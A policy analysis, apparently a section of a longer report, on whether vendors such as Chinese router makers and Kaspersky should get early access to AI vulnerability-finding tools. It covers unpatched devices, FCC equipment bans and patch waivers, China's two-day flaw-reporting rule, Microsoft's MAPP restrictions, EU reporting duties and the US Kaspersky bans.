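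Botnets also make a patch worth more than the earlier calculation showed, because that calculation counted only the harm to each device's owner. If a family's router is in a botnet, hackers may use it to break into a law firm in another country without the family noticing. The family has less reason to patch the router when the harm falls on someone else.

### Patches that nobody installs

In September 2021 Hikvision released a patch for a severe command injection flaw, CVE-2021-36260, in the web server built into many of its cameras. The server passed text from incoming messages to the camera's operating system without checking it. An attacker could put commands in that text, which the camera would run, and take full control without a password.

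Eleven months later, the security company Cyfirma examined about 285,000 Hikvision cameras that it could reach over the internet and found that more than 80,000, or about 28%, were still vulnerable. The share of affected cameras that had been patched was probably lower than 72%, because some of the cameras that weren't vulnerable may never have had the flaw. The sample did not include cameras behind home routers.

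An outside researcher found the flaw, and Hikvision fixed it. A better AI model at Hikvision would not have helped the owners of those 80,000 cameras, because the update already existed and they needed someone to install it.

Automatic updates would have reached many of these devices. A device with automatic updates regularly checks the manufacturer's server for new firmware, verifies a digital signature to confirm the file is genuine, then installs it and restarts. The signature stops criminals from sending fake updates, but it also stops well-meaning outsiders from supplying a repair when the manufacturer won't. The manufacturer can still change the software on every device at once. A Chinese company with good automatic updates is therefore the best placed to protect its customers, but it could also do the most damage if its government ordered it to.

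Resellers add another delay. A company that sells a manufacturer's camera under its own name may have its own version of the firmware. It then has to adapt the manufacturer's patch before its customers can use it, and some companies never do. Buyers who check the manufacturer's website may not find their camera's brand listed there.

End-of-life products are even harder to secure, because there is no patch to install. A manufacturer could use an AI tool to repair old routers cheaply, which might be one of the better uses of early access. But the manufacturer makes money when customers buy new routers, so an AI developer that wanted the old ones fixed would have to make that a condition of access.

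### American bans and security updates

A device that uses radio waves generally needs FCC authorization before anyone can sell it in the US. Since 2022, the FCC has refused to authorize new equipment on its Covered List, a list of products that Congress or security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. All Huawei and ZTE telecom and video equipment is on the list. Hikvision and Dahua cameras are on it only for certain uses, such as police work, guarding government buildings and surveillance of critical infrastructure.

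The FCC's list used to name companies, apart from a 2024 entry for equipment with built-in software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones, and in March 2026 all foreign-made home routers, with exceptions for models that the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security approves. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States*, the security finding behind the router ban linked foreign-made routers to attacks on American communications, energy, transportation and water systems. The ban covers far more than Chinese routers. Even Netgear, an American company, needed an exemption to keep launching new models.

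None of this requires Americans to stop using equipment they already have. But in October 2025 the FCC had also barred changes to equipment on the list, and its rules treat a firmware update as a change. When the FCC added routers to the list, this rule would have blocked security patches for routers already in people's homes. The FCC acknowledged the problem the same day in its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), which allowed updates until March 2027. In May the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended this to at least January 1, 2029.

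The waivers cover products that are on the list because of where they are made. Eleos Compliance reports a similar waiver for power inverters and advanced robots, in addition to those for routers and drones. The FCC has not issued a waiver for equipment that is on the list because of who made it, so a Huawei base station appears to be barred from receiving the patches that a TP-Link router may receive.

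U.S. sales rules also differ by product. In June the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) banned imports and sales of older models from companies listed by 2024, but not routers or drones. The agency also rejected a request to exempt spare parts and replacements for equipment already in use. Dealers had objected, including one that told the agency all its revenue came from Hikvision products and another that had $500,000 of them in stock.

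| Equipment already authorized in the US | May shops still sell it? | May installed devices get security updates? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign-made home routers, drones, power inverters and advanced robots | Yes | Yes, until at least 2029 |
| Huawei and ZTE telecom and video equipment | No | No waiver |
| Hikvision and Dahua cameras for police, government buildings or critical infrastructure | No | No waiver |
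| The same cameras for other uses | Yes | Apparently only after the FCC process recertifies the change |

The last row follows from the July order, which requires a named company to apply for full certification of any change to its products, even those the list does not cover. As written, the order seems to include an urgent patch for a camera in a bakery. It is unclear how strictly the FCC would enforce the rule if Hikvision posted such a patch on its website.

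The argument for the strict rule is serious because an update is the easiest way for a manufacturer to add a backdoor after its product has passed inspection. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the FCC that recertification would prevent such tampering. But FCC certification mainly tests radio emissions. A laboratory that measures a camera's signal strength is unlikely to notice a backdoor in its code, so recertification could delay legitimate patches without catching malicious ones.

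Blocking patches in one country may also make its devices easier to attack. Hikvision would still release the patch in Europe and Asia, and attackers could use it to find the flaw. They could then attack American cameras of the same model, whose owners might not be allowed to receive the patch.

The drone maker DJI also warned that a blanket prohibition would keep owners from installing important safety updates. The FCC replied in its July order that it could handle such cases with limited waivers. In the same document, it proposed a permanent exception for security updates to all listed equipment it had already authorized, and tentatively concluded that this would reduce harm without increasing security risks. But it also asked whether the exception should exclude the named companies. The comment period closed on September 21, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization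 Rules*.

A company that can't sell new models also has less reason to support its old ones. Asus has an exemption until March 2028, but TP-Link was still waiting for one in September (TechSpot, *Asus routers escape US router ban, but TP-Link is still waiting*, 2026). The FCC has also turned back TP-Link's newest routers, alleging inaccurate paperwork and excessive power levels (Hill, *FCC rebuffs TP-Link again as it attempts to sell Wi-Fi 8 gear*, 2026). TP-Link plans to assemble routers in Mississippi, perhaps from early 2027 (Holt, *TP-Link moves to assemble routers in the US following an import ban*, 2026). That may not be enough, because under the FCC's July proposal a router would count as foreign unless it was made in the US and American parts accounted for at least 65% of its component costs.

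### European restrictions

European governments have concentrated on phone networks and sensitive buildings, and have placed few restrictions on household routers. In November 2022, Britain told government departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the maker was subject to China's national intelligence law. In July 2024, Germany agreed with its phone companies that they would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and replace the two companies' management software in the rest of the network by the end of 2029. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed powers to require such removals from mobile networks across the EU.

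These measures set dates for removing the equipment and generally let operators patch it until then. For that interim period, this is a better arrangement than the American one. A German phone company can patch a flawed Huawei base station this week and still meet the 2029 deadline for replacing the software that manages it.

### Consequences for the four positions

There is too much of this equipment to replace quickly. Britain gave its phone companies seven years to take Huawei out of 5G, and no government has a comparable program for household routers. Replacing a Chinese router with an American one would also give little protection once the American one went out of support, as the KV botnet showed. A stronger argument for excluding Chinese vendors from early access is that Chinese operators ran all three botnets, so Chinese agencies plainly have a use for flaws in the products those vendors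 would be repairing.

Supporters of inclusion shouldn't lead with market share, because it doesn't show how many owners install patches. An AI developer deciding whom to help should ask each vendor how many devices installed its last urgent patch within 30 days, and how long it supports each model. A vendor that can't answer the first question probably shouldn't get even the tool's findings until it can, except those about flaws that attackers are already using.

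Scanning and notifying looks most promising for telecom equipment, because a country has only a few phone companies, which employ engineers and can install a patch without waiting for millions of households. But the FCC would have to allow American owners of Huawei equipment to install the patch. Otherwise, even if an American security firm found a flaw in a Huawei base station and persuaded Huawei to repair it, US rules would keep the repair from the American phone company that needs it. Extending the router waiver to named companies would fix this, and the FCC could limit it to patches that an independent laboratory had compared with the previous firmware.

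Any country tiers for access to AI security tools would need to reflect where the equipment is used. Vietnam had more devices in the Raptor Train botnet than Germany did, and Huawei is growing fastest in countries that an American list would probably place in a middle tier. If phone companies in those countries have to wait for each new AI model, the people best placed to check Chinese equipment will have older tools than security teams in countries that have already removed it.

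## What Chinese law does with a newly found flaw

If an American security firm tells Huawei about a flaw in a base station, Chinese law requires Huawei to tell the government within two days, which may be weeks before a patch is ready.

The duty comes from the RMSV, which China's industry ministry, police ministry and internet regulator issued together in July 2021. It took effect that September.

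### The regulations, article by article

The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* summarizes the regulation's main articles, and *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) explains who each duty applies to.

| Article | Whom it binds | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Everyone | Do not unlawfully collect, sell or publish flaws |
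| 5 | Vendors, network operators and platforms that collect flaws | Keep a channel open for reports and store records of them for six months |
| 7 | Vendors | Verify a flaw at once, report it to the industry ministry within two days, repair it and warn affected users |
| 9 | People and organizations that find, collect or publish flaws | Do not publish before the vendor has a repair, release attack tools, or give unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the vendor |
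| 10 | Platforms that collect flaws | Register with the industry ministry |

The two-day deadline in Article 7 starts when a vendor detects a flaw or becomes aware of one. The same deadline applies whether a router maker finds the flaw itself with a model like Mythos or learns of it in an email from someone in California.

*Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations* (Paganini, 2021) quotes what the vendor must report: the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and reach. Exploit code isn't on the list, but a skilled attacker can often write an exploit from a good technical description.

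The law sets no comparable deadline for repairs. Intrinsec (2024), a security firm, reports that companies must fix flaws within 48 hours, but according to Duan and Xie, the law requires only that they do so in a timely manner. Customers therefore don't know when they will get a patch, even though the government knows when it will hear about the flaw.

Sources disagree about whether anyone besides vendors has to report. Duan and Xie say that only vendors must report within two days, and that the regulations merely encourage independent finders to tell the state. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) think companies must also report flaws in products they use. In practice, a finder who wants a flaw fixed has to tell the vendor, and the vendor then has to tell the ministry.

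Article 9 also gives the finder less leverage over the vendor. In the West, a finder can threaten to publish if the vendor does nothing. A finder in China who wants to publish before there is a patch must first assess the risk with the vendor and then ask the industry and police ministries, which decide whether to allow it. During major national events, publishing any product flaw requires police approval.

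The restriction on telling foreigners affects defenders as well as the trade in cyberweapons. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, argued that it just blocks that trade, since researchers can still inform a foreign manufacturer. However, a researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in a Chinese router may tell its maker but not the German phone company that has installed 100,000 of these routers.

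A vendor that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $7,000 to $70,000. That is negligible for a company the size of Huawei, so if large companies comply, it is probably because they need the government's goodwill.

Western companies can have the same duty. According to Linklaters, the regulations cover foreign-owned businesses in mainland China but don't seem to cover companies registered abroad. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign manufacturers on a list of companies that submit flaws in their own industrial products. Apple and Cisco, both Glasswing partners, have Chinese subsidiaries. It is unclear whether a subsidiary must report flaws its American parent knows about. If it must, some of Glasswing's findings already go to the ministry, even though Chinese vendors are excluded.

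The two-day rule appears unchanged in 2026. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes the regulations in its guide to current Chinese law. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law* translates the parent statute as amended in 2025. Newer measures have mostly extended the system. In September 2026, a conference in China named the first companies to support a national database of AI security flaws (Sina, *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位*, 2026). In November, the industry ministry's platform and 18 private platforms signed a code of conduct on collecting, assessing and publishing flaws (Yicai, *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约*, 2026).

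### Where a report goes

The industry ministry's platform doesn't publish the flaws it receives, but Article 7 requires it to share them with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team. CNCERT/CC runs its own database, whose charter provides for giving flaw data to "technology collaboration organizations" so they can protect their customers.

Cary and Del Rosso looked up those organizations. One was the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Another was Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. A third was a center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defense.

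| Step | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor tells the industry ministry | Article 7 | Documented duty |
| Ministry tells the police ministry and CNCERT/CC | Article 7 | Documented duty |
| CNCERT/CC tells its partners, including State Security's Beijing office | Database charter and partner list | Documented arrangement, but outsiders don't know which unpatched flaws it covers or how soon |
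| State Security gives the flaw to hackers | The agency's mission and past conduct | Inferred |

Outsiders can't easily check the third step, because only Chinese citizens with a Chinese phone number may log in to the ministry's platform, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

There is some evidence that the system works badly. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. The database normally publishes flaws once there is a patch, so Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the ministry isn't telling manufacturers about flaws that others report. One foreign manufacturer told them it was reporting flaws in its own products but receiving no reports in return. Another possible explanation is that the ministry passes less to CNCERT/CC than the regulations require, in which case less would also reach State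 Security by this route.

But State Security also gets flaws more directly, through a second national database that it runs. The regulations encourage finders to report to this database, and private security companies that support it must supply it with flaws. Those in the top tier must employ at least 20 flaw researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. From the membership rules, Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the 151 member companies had to provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. These figures are not counts of what the companies delivered.

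Cary and Del Rosso obtained membership lists for the industry ministry's databases, and 48 of the 103 companies on them also contributed to the Ministry of State Security's. If a router maker reports a flaw only to the industry ministry, a security company that belongs to both systems could therefore still pass it to the intelligence service, although nobody has shown this happening.

The system also has defensive uses. If security companies can see a report before the patch is ready, they can write rules that detect attempts to exploit the flaw. A team at the ministry's mobile app database helps companies with repairs.

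### Evidence that China uses reported flaws

The best evidence of misuse predates the 2021 rules. In 2017 the threat intelligence company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that State Security's database had probably held back severe flaws so that hackers could use them first. The database then deleted its historical data and started again. Companies reported flaws voluntarily then, so this shows what State Security was willing to do with reports, but not how many it gets under the current rules.

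Later accounts often make the link sound more certain. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the US congressional commission USCC, states as fact that China's Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* says the Atlantic Council study makes clear that information about flaws goes to state-sponsored hackers. The study documents that organizations with ties to hacking have access to this information, and argues that they would be negligent not to use it.

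The main evidence from after the rule is Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022*, which found that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the regulations. Cary and Del Rosso, who quote the report, acknowledge that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

Even a longer rise would have other possible causes. In 2017 China stopped its researchers from traveling to foreign hacking contests, where they had revealed flaws to manufacturers, and started contests at home. It also held competitions to automate the search for flaws. The number of companies supporting the Ministry of State Security's vulnerability database grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Analysts can count only the zero-days that someone detects, so better detection would raise the total even if hackers' behavior didn't change.

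Comparing Chinese groups with groups from countries without such a rule would help show whether the rule increased zero-day use. Suppose (with invented numbers) that known zero-day use by Chinese groups rose from 6 a year to 12 after the rule, while use by the other groups rose from 5 to 10. Both doubled, so the rule would probably not be the cause. If the other groups had stayed at 5, the evidence that the rule was a cause would be much stronger, and stronger still if most of the additional Chinese zero-days were in products whose makers had to report to the ministry.

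Neither Microsoft nor Cary and Del Rosso traced a specific attack to a specific report made under the regulations. This is only weak evidence that no such attack occurred, because an intelligence service would try to hide the connection.

### The penalty on Alibaba Cloud

In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that records events in a huge number of programs. The company told the Apache Software Foundation, the American organization that maintains Log4j. In December the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its flaw-sharing platform for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

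Log4j was not Alibaba's product. Duan and Xie read the law as leaving the company free to tell Apache and only encouraging it to tell the state. Cary and Del Rosso take the penalty as a sign that the ministry expects reports on other companies' code too. But partners in the platform may have had extra obligations, so the case doesn't settle what an ordinary researcher must do.

The case also shows that, in the regulations' early months, a large Chinese company did not automatically report a flaw to the state first. Other companies have had good reason to be more careful since then.

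### Microsoft's early warnings to Chinese security firms

The closest precedent for early access is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies around the world details of flaws in Microsoft's products before they are public. Members can then send their customers rules that recognize attacks, which gives the customers some protection while they install Microsoft's patch. Chinese companies were among the members.

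Microsoft had trouble with the program before 2025. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking details of a Windows flaw in breach of its confidentiality agreement.

In July 2025 hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization, and compromised dozens of government agencies and companies. According to Microsoft's chronology, as reported by ProPublica, Chinese hackers were exploiting weaknesses in SharePoint as early as July 7 and found a way around the patch Microsoft released on July 8. Microsoft then issued a stronger patch.

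When attacks begin the day before a patch, the timing suggests that someone leaked the advance notice but doesn't prove it, because the hackers could also have found the flaw themselves. Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that several cybersecurity experts suspected a leak from MAPP. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft investigated the possibility.

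| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Hackers exploited SharePoint before the first patch | Reported by Microsoft from its own analysis |
| Some of the hackers were Chinese | Attributed by Microsoft and others |
| The flaw leaked from MAPP | Suspected |
| A Chinese member passed it to the state under the RMSV | Speculation |

Microsoft restricted the program without publicly establishing that there had been a leak. A Microsoft spokesperson told Bloomberg that the change applies to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments." *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that those members no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, and get only a general written description. The title of FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability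 Information* (2025) therefore overstates the change.

Chinese members of MAPP had a possible motive for leaking that was unrelated to the two-day rule. A security company that belonged to both MAPP and State Security's database would have received details of valuable flaws from Microsoft while having to deliver a quota of flaws to an intelligence service.

MAPP is a good precedent for caution about security companies, but a poorer one for caution about vendors. Microsoft could write its own patch without help from China, so restricting Chinese members didn't delay repairs. Withholding a report from a Chinese router maker would delay them. A finder can copy part of Microsoft's solution by sending a written description first and supplying exploit code only if the vendor's engineers can't reproduce the flaw.

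### A timeline for one router flaw

Suppose a German phone company finds a flaw in a Chinese router model with 10 million units in use outside China, and reports it to the manufacturer on day 0. The manufacturer tells the industry ministry on day 2 and releases a patch on day 60. As in the earlier example, 30% of the devices eventually install the patch.

| Interval | Who probably knows about the flaw | Whom they could attack |
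| --- | --- | --- |
| Before day 0 | The finder, and anyone who found the flaw independently | All owners |
| Days 0 to 2 | Also the manufacturer's security staff | All owners |
| Days 2 to 60 | Also the industry ministry, then the police ministry and CNCERT/CC, and possibly State Security | All owners |
| After day 60 | Anyone who compares the old firmware with the new | Owners without the patch: 10 million at first, 7 million in the end |

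The Chinese state can know about the flaw for up to 58 days before any owner can install a repair. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* predicted that spies would exploit such gaps. State Security would probably use the flaw quietly against a few valuable targets, such as a foreign ministry or a defense contractor, because a mass attack would expose it. Chinese owners are also at risk, because the police ministry hacks targets inside China and might use the flaw against dissidents who own the same router.

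Other attackers may exploit a flaw before it is patched. In August 2026 researchers at a California company used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that attackers began trying to exploit it while PHP's developers were still preparing the patch. It also cites Google's incident responders, who found that exploitation of new flaws now begins, on average, seven days before the official patch.

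After day 60, criminals are probably the greater danger to most households, because the patch helps anyone locate the flaw. Owners in China may be especially exposed. A week after the PHP flaw became public, the United States had fixed more than a quarter of its potentially vulnerable services, compared with 4% in China. In an essay summarized by InternetUA, Chang Che argues that China has become good at collecting flaws but is much worse at repairing them at scale.

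If the German company says nothing, the Chinese government gets no report, but nobody gets a patch. Silence is the better choice only if Chinese hackers and other attackers probably wouldn't find the flaw themselves, and the government, if told, would do serious damage in the 58 days.

The German company can improve the odds by shortening the wait for a patch. A patch on day 14 would leave the state 12 days instead of 58. Before revealing the flaw, the company could ask the manufacturer to assign engineers and agree on a release date. If the request included no technical details, the manufacturer would have little to report, so the two-day reporting period would probably start only when the engineers were ready to work. The ministry might object if it saw this as evasion. The company could also tell other phone companies on day 0 how to block the attack, to protect at least some owners during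 those 12 days.

Shorter publication deadlines help in the same way, but only if the manufacturer can meet them. A patch released on day 60 would just meet Project Zero's 2027 deadline, but under its 2028 deadline, attackers everywhere could read about this flaw a month before the patch was available.

### What Western governments receive

The US has no general law that makes vendors report every new flaw to the government. Its agencies look for flaws themselves or buy them. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes an Atlantic Council report that recommends strengthening the US supply of exploits to compete with China. The US government therefore also wants flaws, and its restraint lies partly in how it gets them.

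The US government uses the vulnerabilities equities process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw it knows of or keep the flaw secret for a time. A board of intelligence agencies such as the NSA and civilian departments such as Commerce weighs the flaw's value for spying or law enforcement against the harm to everyone who uses the product. The public rarely learns about individual decisions, and the board could lawfully keep a flaw in a Chinese router secret.

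The EU does require reports, under Article 14 of its Cyber Resilience Act. Since September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send a national response team and ENISA a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days after a repair or workaround becomes available, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*.

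| | China | EU | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a vendor must report | Any flaw in its products | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting | Nothing in general |
| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours | None |
| Who receives the report | Industry ministry | National response team and ENISA | Nobody |

The European deadline is shorter, but it starts only when the manufacturer learns that attackers are using the flaw. This makes the law much less useful to an intelligence service, because at least one attacker already has the flaw when the report arrives. In the router example, the manufacturer would have nothing to report to European authorities on day 2. If attacks began on day 20 and it noticed immediately, it would have to warn them by day 21. The law would cover the manufacturer wherever it is based, because it applies to products sold in the EU.

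Reporting an unpublished flaw to ENISA could put a Chinese manufacturer in a difficult position, because Article 9 of the RMSV bars giving such flaws to foreign organizations other than the vendor. The ban covers people who find, collect or publish flaws, so a manufacturer could argue that it doesn't apply to reports on its own products. An AI developer should ask a Chinese vendor how it handles this conflict before sending findings, since a vendor that won't warn European authorities about an ongoing attack is a poor partner.

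Any government that collects unpatched flaws creates a target for theft. Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer bug bounty programs, told The Record in 2021 that the biggest problem with the Chinese rule would be other countries copying it, because each would then have a collection of flaws that its adversaries could steal. Europe's database would be less valuable to a thief, but it still holds information worth stealing.

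Microsoft's test for MAPP members therefore now needs more precise wording. Taken literally, "required to report vulnerabilities to their governments" could describe European manufacturers as well as Chinese ones. A better test would be whether a government can demand flaws that nobody is exploiting yet and pass them to its intelligence service. On the public evidence, China's rules clearly allow the first and probably allow the second, while the EU's reporting duty doesn't cover unexploited flaws.

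## Whether a security company can be separated from its state: the Kaspersky case

Chinese vendors must report every new flaw to the state, but Russian companies mostly have to help only when the Federal Security Service (FSB) asks. The best-documented case is Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company founded and majority-owned by Eugene Kaspersky, a Russian who lives in Russia. The company's researchers have exposed some of the most advanced hacking operations ever made public, but the US government banned its software from federal agencies in 2017 and from the entire US market in 2024.

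A security company's business is studying other people's code, while a router maker mostly needs help with its own. The security company could therefore do more good with an AI security tool than the router maker could, and also more harm.

### What antivirus software can do on a computer

Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can read any file on the machine. It compares files with signatures, patterns taken from known malware. If a file looks suspicious, the software may upload it for the company's analysts to examine. It also downloads new signatures and program code, usually without asking the user each time.

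Antivirus software needs these powers to work, and American products have them too. The Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018), a court filing, describes how Russia could abuse each of them. Russian agents could take a file on the pretext of checking it for malware, disguise malicious code as a security update, or withhold an update that the customer needed. According to the filing, Russia could do this "with or without the company's cooperation."

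In September 2017 the U.S. Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to find Kaspersky's products within 30 days, plan their removal within 60, and start removing them after 90. At a House hearing in November, the department's Jeanette Manfra testified that about 15% of the agencies that had reported had found some. The software had often come bundled with another product the agency bought. In December Congress extended the ban to the entire federal government.

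### The secret files on a home computer

Much of the alarm in 2017 came from one incident. Press reports, summarized by The Moscow Times (2018), said Russian hackers had obtained NSA hacking tools in 2015. Investigators believed the hackers had exploited Kaspersky's antivirus on an NSA worker's home computer. The New York Times reported that Israeli hackers had broken into Kaspersky's network, found the NSA code there and alerted the agency. According to a passage a congressman read at the November hearing, the Israelis had also seen Russian government hackers using Kaspersky's access to search for American secrets.

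Kaspersky searched its logs and gave its own account in *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. Its analysts had been looking for tools of the Equation Group, a hacking group widely linked to the NSA. In September 2014, their signatures matched files on a computer near Baltimore, and the antivirus uploaded an archive containing them. The archive held malware, its source code and four Word documents with classification markings. An analyst told Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted. The company found no sign that the files had left its network.

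According to Kaspersky's logs, the files could also have leaked through a backdoor in a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. The computer's user had installed the copy in October 2014, apparently after turning off the antivirus. Anyone who controlled the backdoor could have copied files from the machine.

| How Russian intelligence could have got the files | Public evidence | Did it need Kaspersky's help? |
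| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaspersky handed them over | No direct evidence | Yes |
| Russian hackers used Kaspersky's systems | Press accounts of what the Israelis saw | No |
| Hackers used the backdoor in the pirated software | Logs of the infection, but not of a theft | No |

Outsiders can't easily check Kaspersky's account because the company deleted the archive, though it did offer all its data on the incident for an independent audit. Even if the account is true, American secrets reached a Russian company through the normal working of its software. If the press accounts of the Israeli break-in are right, a foreign intelligence service got inside the company. An AI developer that gave Kaspersky reports of unpatched flaws would have to worry about break-ins as well as the FSB's legal powers.

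### What Russian law requires

The Department of Homeland Security asked Peter Maggs, a law professor, for an opinion on Russian law. According to the Internet Governance Project (2018), Maggs concluded that Kaspersky belonged to a class of internet companies that must store certain data in Russia and provide it to the FSB. He also concluded that Kaspersky had to install equipment that would let the FSB monitor its traffic with customers.

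Kaspersky disagreed and commissioned a reply from Kaj Hober, a professor at Uppsala University. The *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober* argues that the storage rules don't apply to Kaspersky because it doesn't carry messages between internet users. Hober also finds that the law on investigations creates no duty to install FSB equipment.

Hober's opinion supports the American case on the more important point, because he reads article 15 of the law on the FSB as obliging private companies to assist the agency when it asks, within limits set by the law. In its summary of the opinion, Kaspersky writes that the FSB may ask the company to cooperate but that the company is "not obliged to do so," which is hard to reconcile with Hober's text. When the US Commerce Department raised the same duty in 2024, Kaspersky didn't dispute it.

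Hober adds that the FSB's requests must fall within its legal powers and that companies can appeal to prosecutors and courts. These protections have some value in an ordinary dispute, but probably little when an intelligence service wants a secret. CNA, an American research organization, concluded in August 2025 that the Russian state can coerce any company or hacker in the country's cyber sector, although it doesn't control all of them all the time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as quoted by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that pressure to help the FSB could increase in wartime.

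A duty that applies only on request is in one way less dangerous than China's two-day rule, because the FSB has to know what to ask for. A flaw report might sit in Kaspersky's files for weeks without any official knowing about it. But if the company publicly joined a program like Glasswing, the FSB would know to ask for the program's flaw reports.

### Proven misconduct and exposure to compulsion

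The evidence on whether Kaspersky spied for Russia is very different from the evidence on whether Russia could make it spy, though people often treat the two as one question.

Manfra told Congress in 2017 that the Department of Homeland Security had no conclusive evidence of a breach of federal systems through Kaspersky's products. The review was still going on, and she declined to discuss some matters in public. The department relied partly on classified material, though it maintained that the public evidence was enough to justify its order. In its complaint against the ban, Kaspersky (2018) pointed out that no court had ever made a finding against it.

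US intelligence later went further. *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023), a one-page assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, alleges that former Russian intelligence officers at the company share identifying data about clients with serving officers. That would be misconduct rather than compulsion. But the assessment gives no case, date or document that an outsider could check. It also counts Eugene Kaspersky among the former intelligence officers. The department's 2018 filing made the narrower claim that he had worked for the defense ministry after graduating from a school overseen by the KGB, the Soviet security service. Kaspersky says he was a software engineer at a defense ministry institute and never worked for the KGB.

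The evidence on the second question is much stronger, and American courts decided that it was enough. Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled that the ban was "prophylactic, not punitive." The court reasoned that Congress didn't have to wait for proof of harm, given how likely a compromise was and how much damage it could do. It also gave weight to the fact that the law covered only the government's own computers, so everyone else could still buy the software.

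The Internet Governance Project, a research group, objected that the argument about access to files would apply to any antivirus company, and that other countries could use it to ban American software. This is a good objection to the argument about access, but the American case depended on deep access combined with Russian jurisdiction. Russia could reasonably apply the same test to Microsoft, which has deep access and is under the jurisdiction of a state that Russia considers a rival.

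The difference between misconduct and legal exposure matters to an AI developer because a company can answer a charge of misconduct by opening its records, but it can't change the laws it is subject to by behaving well. If exposure alone is enough to exclude a company, Kaspersky would not qualify for early access even with a spotless record.

### Transparency centers and the 2024 ban

In October 2017 Kaspersky announced that it would let independent experts inspect its source code and future updates, as DW's *Kaspersky denies aiding Russia* reported. It later opened transparency centers, including one in Madrid, where governments and customers could examine its code. It also moved its processing of North American users' threat data to Switzerland.

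This kind of inspection can catch a backdoor in the code that inspectors see. But as at the Huawei center, it is hard to match the inspected code to the code in use, and antivirus software changes far more often than base station software. Inspectors also learn things that could help an attacker. At the 2017 House hearing, a congressman raised a report that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a Russian defense agency review the source code of ArcSight, a security program that parts of the US military used. The worry was that the reviewers might find flaws and keep them secret.

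The Commerce Department began its own case after a referral from the Justice Department in August 2021. It told Kaspersky of its initial decision in October 2023, received the company's proposals in January 2024, and announced a ban that June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gave three grounds:

1. Kaspersky is subject to Russian jurisdiction and must comply with the government's requests.
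2. Its software gives it access to sensitive data about Americans.
3. It could install malicious software or withhold updates from chosen customers.

Kaspersky later said publicly that it had offered to let an independent reviewer check its updates and detection rules. The bureau's detailed response is confidential, but the published decision gives the main reasons for rejecting the company's proposals. Changing its US staff and operations would still leave employees in Russia with access to the systems. Kaspersky's leaders could rewrite internal data rules at will, and its engineers could get around them by designing flaws into the source code.

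The bureau's best argument is that Kaspersky could help the Russian state in ways that a reviewer would never see. Suppose the FSB writes new malware and tells Kaspersky not to detect it. A reviewer could check every update and find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from a signature that the company didn't write. Kaspersky's scanning also gives it early knowledge of flaws in other companies' software and a list of machines that run that software. It could pass both to Russian hackers without changing any of its code.

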